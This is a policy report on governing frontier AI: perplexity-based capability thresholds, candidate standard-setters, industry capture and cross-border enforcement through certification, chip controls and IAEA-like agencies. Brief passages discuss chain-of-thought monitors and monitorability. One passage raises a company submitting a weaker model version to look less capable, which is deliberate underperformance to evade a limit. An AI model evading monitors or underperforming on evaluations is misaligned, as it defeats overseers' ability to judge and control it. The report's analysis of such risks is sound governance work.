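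|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. He doesn't propose a number. The range in the last row is his extrapolation of where new abilities may appear, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that it is not his proposed limit. One achievement he suggests requiring is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs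 of misconduct. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could start producing major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve their monitoring.

In June, Altman and Pachocki called for coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September, Pachocki (2026) called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, and Exame reports that he favoured voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common safety standards.

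On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles. One would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The other would require a developer to show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. They called perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposed using it with other evaluations to set the thresholds. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

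They argue for common standards on competitive grounds. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were taking comparable care. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "real competitive cost". If everyone has to stop at the same point, a careful company loses less by stopping. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and most of them are still missing. A developer could not yet tell from it when to stop training or what evidence would let it start again.

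Perplexity also fits the second principle much better than the first. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predict the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. By this measure AI passed humans years ago, when no model could do most office work. Perplexity can rank models from weaker to stronger, but it can't show how far a model is above or below a person, so a limit "relative to people" will need a different measure.

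### Can companies compare their perplexity scores?

The published scores can't be compared directly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, each giving it a total negative log-probability of 20. If one company's tokeniser splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's splits it into 20, the models' log-perplexities are 20/25, or 0.80, and 20/20, or 1.00. This difference comes entirely from the tokenisers, yet it is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

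The known solution to this part of the problem is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example then score 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this unit after Microsoft became the first company to follow OpenAI's example. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Suleyman called that access a special case.

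The choice of text is harder to settle. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. A test on OpenAI's internal code could favour OpenAI, whose models may have learned from similar code, and a company whose models mainly handle Chinese prose could reasonably object to it. A shared test would need a varied collection of texts that no developer had trained on, kept by an organisation that all of them trusted. Any company that obtained the collection could train on it to improve its score. But a company trying to stay under a capability limit would want its model to look worse than it is and might submit an early version, so the organisation would have to confirm which version it had received.

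Even within one company the series has gaps. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the published curve does not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts that, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Small errors will matter more as scores fall. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki warns that the loss cannot reach zero and that nobody knows how low it can go, so ever smaller improvements in loss may come with larger leaps in ability.

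The most serious objection is that perplexity, even if measured perfectly, describes a model as it stands after pretraining. Much of the progress of recent years came in later stages, when developers trained models to reason at length and to use tools. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Pachocki concedes the point. A limit on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of that progress, and one imposed now would give companies a good reason to shift their effort from pretraining to later stages, which perplexity does not measure.

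O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, concludes that checkpoints should instead test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits of their access and behave safely in isolated environments. He writes that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do "when handed an API key", the password that lets software use an online service. This is a strong argument against using perplexity as a pass mark, but a weaker one against using it as a trigger, which only has to identify models that deserve close testing. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger because it reflects gains from using compute more efficiently, which a compute threshold misses. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains, as a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued in a personal capacity.

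Pachocki's proposal fits that more modest role, since he wants perplexity combined with other measurements. A workable version would probably use bits per byte on a secret common text to decide when the full cyber test begins, and add a screening test for models that improved after pretraining. Anthropic prefers tests of ability, according to thezvi, who complains that it has not named a specific alternative. The company may also be unable to publish its scores until 14 December, when restrictions on its public statements following its stock-market listing end.

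### ISO and the European standards bodies

Somebody would have to keep the secret text, choose the hacking tasks and revise both. ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have long written international standards, and they handle AI through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China.

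Members first vote on whether to take up a proposal. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the subcommittee comments on it until its members reach broad consensus. At the enquiry stage, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the subcommittee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the text still needs technical changes, a final vote follows. The process usually takes between 18 months and three years. By comparison, AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving almost all of it in six months, on the more generous harness.

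ISO can publish less formal specifications sooner, but its AI work so far has concentrated on how organisations manage themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires policies, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can be certified under it without measuring whether its model can break into a network. The great strength of ISO and IEC is their reach, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards when suitable ones exist. A text from SC 42 can therefore enter the law of many countries without a new treaty.

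Standards from the European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are tied more directly to the law, because a company that follows one of their "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply with the EU rules that standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead had independent experts draft a code of practice, which they finished in under ten months with comments from about a thousand participants. This suggests that a small drafting group with a deadline can work several times faster than a committee of national delegations, though the code describes developers' duties in more general terms than a laboratory test would need.

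### AI safety institutes

The government institutes that test frontier models know the problems of measurement first-hand, and they can revise a test in weeks. Kristina Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, proposed three ways for them to help write international standards. The institutes of countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration could work together; the United States and some of those countries could work with China; or the institutes could contribute their expertise to a process open to every state. Fort thought all three could run at the same time, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

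The arrangement among the Seoul countries has progressed furthest, through the institutes' international network. The arrangement with China has not produced a shared test, although Chinese organisations formed a counterpart to the institutes in 2025. At the global level, the institutes have no central role in the UN scientific panel or ISO.

Their independence has limits as well. They don't sell models, which is an advantage over the companies, but they usually need a company's permission to test a model before release. They also depend on the government of the day. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025 and gave them a stronger focus on national security. Another state might hesitate to accept a passing result from a body whose priorities can change after an election.

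### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The AI companies have the most direct plan. In the summer of 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei) each published a proposal for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the three proposals. All three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They differed over how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted it to have the most. He asked for a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

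Hassabis's model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

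FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates brokers in the United States and is funded mostly by the firms it oversees. It writes rules of conduct, licenses individual brokers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Its legal authority rests on compulsory membership and federal supervision. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a broker cannot escape the rules by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, normally after public comment. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a member until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

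The planned authority has neither arrangement, so a developer that disliked its tests could leave or never join, and nobody outside the industry would have to approve the rules. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The lack of a supervisor also creates a legal risk for the founders. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and a pact not to train beyond a certain perplexity could look like such an agreement. The SEC's close supervision helps to shield FINRA's rules from antitrust claims. Without similar protection, the authority might still be able to write test methods safely, but it would be more exposed to antitrust claims if it tried to impose the common limits that OpenAI wants.

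### A treaty body

A body created by treaty could give its standards legal force in every member state. The usual objection is that this would be slow, because states must first negotiate and ratify the treaty. After that, the pace depends on whether they put the technical standards in the main text or somewhere easier to amend. The International Civil Aviation Organization keeps its technical standards in annexes that a council of 36 states can amend by a two-thirds vote. An amendment takes effect unless a majority of all members objects, and a state that can't comply must notify the organisation of the difference. A new aviation standard takes about two years on average, no longer than an ISO standard. An AI treaty could fix the duty to test in its main text and leave the hacking tasks and pass marks to a technical committee.

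Such a committee would still need people who know how to test frontier models, and most of them work for the companies or the institutes. It would also be only partly independent. Companies would have no vote, but a state with a leading AI industry would have a strong incentive to argue for a pass mark that its own developers would accept.

| Author | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
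| ISO/IEC and the European bodies | Usually 18 months to three years | Strong on procedure, with little access to unreleased models | National bodies vote, but companies supply many of the experts | Worldwide, including the US and China; direct legal effect in the EU for harmonised standards |
| AI safety institutes | Weeks or months | Direct experience of testing frontier models | No product to sell, but reliant on company access and on their governments | Their own countries and network partners |
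| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably months | Closest to the models | Weak without a public supervisor | Companies that choose to join |
| Treaty body | Years to set up, then perhaps two years for each standard | Would have to recruit or borrow it | Free of company votes, open to bargaining between states | Every state that joins |

### The charge of industry capture

In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them", he wrote in a post quoted by The Straits Times. The risk is what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. Companies that write the rules can choose tests their models already pass, or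 require audits that only the largest firms can afford.

OpenAI's political activity partly supports the critics' case. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that company executives were involved with Leading the Future, a political fund that backs industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who co-signed November's call for limits, has been a major donor to the fund. Calvin nevertheless called OpenAI's specific suggestions on auditing and incident reporting good ideas.

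In reply, the companies first cite the need for expertise. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to hire world-class staff and pay for large-scale computing. The companies can also point to actions that are hard to explain as self-interest. They asked for government oversight before they planned to do without it. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Amodei was still calling on 30 November for legislation with compulsory risk assessments and independent testing.

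The charge applies to some parts of a standard more than others. Requiring costly audits would burden small companies such as Cohere most. A limit on perplexity would stop the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, but it would also prevent a challenger from overtaking them. Neither effect shows what the drafters intended, but both are reasons to have an outsider approve a rule before it takes effect. The present plan doesn't provide for such approval.

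FINRA's history suggests that supervision improves self-regulation without making it reliable. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm before his fraud collapsed in 2008, and both missed it. For AI, company engineers should probably draft the test methods, where their knowledge is hardest to replace, and a public body should set the trigger, the pass mark and the reporting deadline. Those three choices determine how much risk other people must accept, and the companies that profit from the models have the weakest claim to make them.

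## How could standards be enforced across borders?

An international body can't fine OpenAI for skipping a cyber test. Courts and regulators have power over a company only where it operates or sells, and states rarely give that power to an outside organisation. States therefore have to enforce international standards themselves, by passing laws, inspecting laboratories and fining developers. But a state can adopt a standard and then fail to enforce it. Lax rules may attract investment or help its companies catch up with rivals, while much of the harm from a badly tested model falls on other countries.

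### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. This is known as jurisdictional certification. It would cover all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, and it would work in four steps:

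1. **Minimum standard.** Regulators from the member states agree on what every member's law must require. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for large training projects, for the firms that run them and for the operators of large data centres.
2. **Audit.** The organisation checks that a state has put the standard into law and that its regulator is able to enforce it. It would probably look at results too, since a state can pass a good law and never use it.
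3. **Certificate.** A state that passes the audit receives a certificate, which it can lose later.
4. **Trade consequences.** Other members refuse to import AI products from uncertified states, or goods that depend on such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.

Suppose the minimum standard includes the cyber test, and auditors find that a regulator has never opened a test log. The state could lose its certificate even if none of its developers had failed the test. Every developer in the country would then lose foreign customers, so the careful ones would have good reason to press their government for a better regulator.

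The scheme has some practical advantages. Only a company's own government would see inside its laboratories, so rival states would be less likely to learn the company's secrets. A small country without expert staff could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf. Because the licences would cover training as well as sales, the standard could apply to internal models like the one behind the July breach.

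The trade restrictions are harder to get right because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so each member would prefer to keep buying a cheap model while the others stopped. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a state only if it applies the restrictions itself. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state would then risk losing access to the other members' markets. They say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation. They also admit that if a large market left, others might follow, and the scheme could become voluntary or collapse.

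Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban, because they can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model wrote its software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on only the models themselves would be easier to apply but would cost an uncertified state much less. Either ban could lead to a dispute under world trade rules, which generally forbid discrimination between members but allow exceptions for security and for protecting human life.

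### How aviation audits work

No organisation certifies states for AI yet, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has long audited governments in a similar way. Its auditors examine a state's aviation laws, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results.

National regulators impose the penalties for falling short of ICAO's standards, because ICAO itself can't ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards, and puts those that don't in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start new services to the United States, and US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. China and the EU have related policies, as Trager and colleagues point out, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has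 to meet at least some of ICAO's standards.

In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious gaps in how Thailand licensed its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating to Category 2. Thailand replaced its aviation regulator and certified its airlines again, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The FAA did not restore the higher rating until 2025. Audits can therefore change how a government regulates, though slowly, when failing them leads to a loss of business. It's harder to say how many accidents they have prevented. Trager and colleagues attribute much of aviation's safety to the combined work of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports.

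Airlines can legally get around a bad rating by hiring an aircraft and crew from a carrier in a Category 1 country. A large state may also accept the penalty. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia kept hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft leased to its airlines and registered them in Russia. ICAO issued a safety warning and the FAA downgraded Russia's rating, but Russian airlines continued to fly within Russia and to friendly states. The United States had already closed its airspace to them, so the lower rating had little further effect.

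### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work on money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check a country's laws and then use 11 "immediate outcomes" to rate how well those laws work. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to correct them goes on the "grey list". FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on the "black list" and asks its members to take measures against them.

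Banks apply most of the pressure, because they check payments to and from a listed country more closely and sometimes refuse the business. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The true effect may be smaller, because listed countries often have other troubles that drive investors away, but even half of that would concern a government.

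FATF's lists have done much more to change laws than to change how officials apply them. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did not use them effectively. Passing a law before the assessors arrive is the easiest way to avoid a listing. A country's political weight may also help it avoid one, since FATF's members decide by consensus. In 2023 they suspended Russia's membership but did not put it on either list, although Ukraine had asked them to.

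A state could abuse an AI certificate in the same way, by copying the recommended law and hiring officials but never rerunning a developer's tests. Auditors would need evidence that the regulator had used its powers, such as a release it had delayed or a developer's score it had corrected.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Two examples don't prove much, but a review of many more treaties also suggests that enforcement matters. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties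 in those fields more effective.

Trager and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance laws are the most likely to succeed. Their claim goes somewhat further than the study's finding. Trade treaties may work because their members want to trade, and adding an import ban to a safety treaty does not give its members that motive. States may also accept enforcement mainly in agreements they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The study is good evidence against a treaty with no penalties, but weaker evidence that adding penalties would make one work.

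### Access to markets

Governments could withhold three main things from a state or company that ignores the standard: their markets, advanced chips and the leading models. The EU already uses its market this way through the AI Act, but most countries are too small to do so alone. Suppose a country's demands would cost a developer $500 million a year in testing and delays, and the developer earns $200 million a year in profit there. The developer would do better to leave. If six such countries made the same demands and accepted the same test results, leaving all six would cost it $1.2 billion a year, so it would probably stay and run the tests.

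Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a pool of this kind in an October 2026 commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. It would consist of "middle powers", countries with economic weight but without an AI industry to match those of the United States and China. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. To sell in these markets, a developer would have to accept compulsory testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the governments to agree on a safety agenda in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

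The middle powers have moved some way towards this. The September call for an international institution to oversee frontier AI also included demands for compulsory testing and outside review, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). By late October it had the support of more than 30 political leaders. But signing a call does not bind a government to act, and some important markets were missing when it appeared. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that India did not sign, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes Britain's absence. Members of a pool would also be constantly tempted to relax their demands quietly, because any of them could get a new model sooner by doing so.

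Some people doubt that middle powers have any real influence over AI development. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should turn from global governance to national interests. According to *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, he considers trying to influence development a long shot that has become harmful, and would rather see these countries make the use of AI go well at home. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa, who said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to back up such a demand.

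Leicht and the adviser are probably right about a pause. Requiring a test before sale is a much smaller demand, and the EU already does so. But a government that shuts out a leading model also deprives its own companies and hospitals of it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes middle powers' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. A threat to close the market is most believable when buyers can switch to another model that has passed the tests.

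A sales ban also does little about models whose weights anyone can download. The Indian Express notes that such Chinese models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where a regime that governs only Western developers would not reach them. A pool could instead regulate the local banks and software firms that build products on these models. That would cover ordinary commercial use, but criminals who had downloaded the weights would ignore the rules.

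### Access to advanced chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

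Belfield proposes using this concentration to enforce safety rules. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar states without a certificate from importing advanced chips. At home, governments could likewise prevent companies that ignored their regulator from building up large stocks of chips. Belfield would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique ID number, then add random audits to check that the chips were still where their owners said. He expects the whole system to take years or decades to set up.

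The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced that need. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a chip ban would delay an uncertified state more than stop it. A delay may be enough if the state is also losing business.

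In November 2026 the United States put in place part of what cross-border enforcement would need, though for another purpose. US law had long restricted sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but by the middle of the decade those companies appeared free to rent time on the same chips in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule against these rentals on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

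Suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance" and explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer next year, it may need American permission to use chips it bought last year.

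*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the limit is low enough to hinder frontier training. It counts chips in one data centre or in several that share work, so a customer might still rent smaller blocks from unconnected centres. These would be little use for training one large model, but they could run finished models for many users.

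The rule comes closest to jurisdictional certification in its treatment of other governments. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the chips are going to companies headquartered in the US. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that the department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring more licences or lowering their status in the US export system. How well a government supervises its data centres can therefore affect its country's access to chips and the American market.

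The United States judges countries by whether they keep Chinese customers away from AI chips, whereas a certificate for AI safety would judge them by their testing rules. A country with no testing rules can satisfy the United States, while one with excellent rules could still face sanctions for letting Chinese customers in. The United States also makes this judgement alone, without an agreed standard or an international audit. Turning this into a safety regime would mean adding a new condition and persuading other governments that the judgement was fair.

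The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not have a secure legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. Enforcement is uncertain as well. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion.

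### Access to leading models

Most people use frontier models over the internet, so a developer can cut off a whole country much faster than a government can stop a shipment. Anthropic used this power in 2025, when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services. If the leading developers' home governments required them to cut off uncertified states, businesses and scientists in those states would have to use older or weaker models.

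The United States has shown that it can control access, but it has no settled legal system for doing so. BetaKit reported in June that the government had halted the release of an Anthropic model. In August, Leicht's *Locked Down* described American officials as considering restrictions that would limit frontier models to selected groups of trusted partners. The November chip rule, however, removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of a package the government had never enforced, so removing it changed little in practice, but a future scheme would need a new legal basis.

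Cutting off a country's access to a model has drawbacks that chip controls don't. Hospitals and security teams may depend on the model, and a country that loses it during a wave of AI-assisted attacks becomes an easier target. Its users can also turn to a downloadable Chinese model, which no American company can switch off. Threatening a cutoff is therefore most effective while the leading American models are clearly better than the free alternatives.

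Middle powers could make threats of their own, because American developers rely on chips and manufacturing equipment from allied countries. The research group Forethought discusses a bargain in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its frontier models. It warns that the United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. The suggested remedy, for a much later stage, is a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access. No American government is likely to agree to that.

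### When is the threat strong enough?

A simple calculation shows how large these penalties would need to be. Let G be what a state gains from lax rules, L what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they do. If the state cares only about this balance, it will comply when:

G < p × L

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the state complies if the chance of detection, p, is greater than 10/40, or one in four. That chance depends on inspectors and monitoring technology. The response to a breach is also uncertain, because other governments may detect it and then decide that sanctions would be too expensive. If they act only half the time, the expected loss after detection falls from 40 to 20, and the chance of detection has to exceed one in two. Trager and colleagues' idea of making enforcement a condition of certification is meant to prevent such inaction.

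The numbers in this table are invented, like those in the example.

| State | Gain from lax rules | Expected loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports its chips, small home market, sanctions certain | 10 | 40 | Above 25% |
| The same state, sanctions follow half the time | 10 | 20 | Above 50% |
| Makes its own chips, large home market | 30 | 20 | Above 150%, which is impossible |

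The last state would break the rules even if it were certain to be caught. A chip ban does it little harm because it has its own factories, and its developers can earn enough from customers at home. It may also have its own leading models, so losing access to foreign ones matters less. It also gains more from breaking the rules, since it is competing for the lead in a technology with military uses. Other governments are less willing to impose sanctions on it because it can retaliate.

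The United States and China come closest to this description. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China roughly 15% and the EU about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is fully self-sufficient. American companies design the leading chips but depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and Chinese companies rent foreign chips, which suggests that their own are not as good. A ban can therefore hurt China, but it also gives Chinese manufacturers guaranteed customers and a reason to catch up, so the harm probably shrinks the longer the ban lasts.

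Current chip controls don't encourage China to adopt safety standards, because it faces the restrictions whatever its safety rules are. Russia's aviation downgrade had the same weakness. To turn the controls into an incentive, the United States would have to offer to relax them in return for verified safety measures. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects majorities in both parties to support tighter controls and argues that these would strengthen the American position in any treaty talks, but they would do so only if the United States were willing to give some of them up. In the meantime, tighter controls may make talks harder, since analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could test the fragile détente between the two countries.

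Trager and colleagues recognised in 2023 that the great powers' interests diverge on AI, whereas they had largely aligned on aviation and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Certification could still be useful even if it did little to constrain those powers. It would make it harder for a developer to avoid strict rules at home by moving its training to a country without them, because that country would risk losing access to chips and export markets. But this matters only if the leading states have strict rules, and federal testing in the United States is still voluntary.

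## Would an agency modelled on the IAEA or a joint laboratory work?

Jurisdictional certification relies on each government to inspect its own companies. Two other ideas go further. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would have its own inspectors. In a joint laboratory, states would build the most advanced models together instead of checking on each other.

UN Secretary-General Guterres already supported an agency of this kind in 2023, as Miotti and Wasil note in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It is less clear how many governments want one now. In September, Finland and Norway led a call for an institution. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* treats the call as a proposal for such an agency, but Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* presents it as a request to explore the idea.

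### What the IAEA does

The IAEA started work in 1957. Its job is to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that states don't use them as cover for making weapons. Its strongest powers come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Every party to the treaty, except the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency.

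A state with such an agreement declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors visit, take measurements and compare the results with the state's accounts. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They aim to detect whether a set amount has gone missing, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Most states have since accepted it.

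If the agency's 35-state board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006, and the Council later imposed sanctions on both. North Korea built a bomb anyway. The United States and China each have a veto in the Council, so an AI agency that depended on it could not penalise the two countries with the most advanced models.

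States that accept IAEA inspections get technical help with cancer treatment, crop breeding and nuclear power, among other things. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, adds that inspections give countries without a nuclear industry an assurance about other countries' facilities that none of them could obtain alone. British and American institutes already test frontier models before release, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

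The IAEA's safeguards deal with the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The agency also writes safety standards on subjects such as reactor design and radiation protection, but these are largely advisory. They bind only the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. Each state decides whether to put them into law, and a national regulator licenses the reactors. The agency's experts review a power plant's safety only if the government invites them.

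Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often blur this difference. An agency that had to approve every frontier model before release would have compulsory powers over safety, which the IAEA lacks. An agency that searched for secret training runs would be closer to the IAEA's safeguards work. The July breach was a safety failure during a company's own testing, so the IAEA's advisory work on safety is a closer parallel than its binding inspections.

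### Designs for an AI agency

In 2023, Ho and colleagues described four institutions that became the starting point for many later designs. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards. The Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Frontier AI Collaborative would help poorer countries use advanced models. One of its precedents is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for states whose normal supply fails. The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models.

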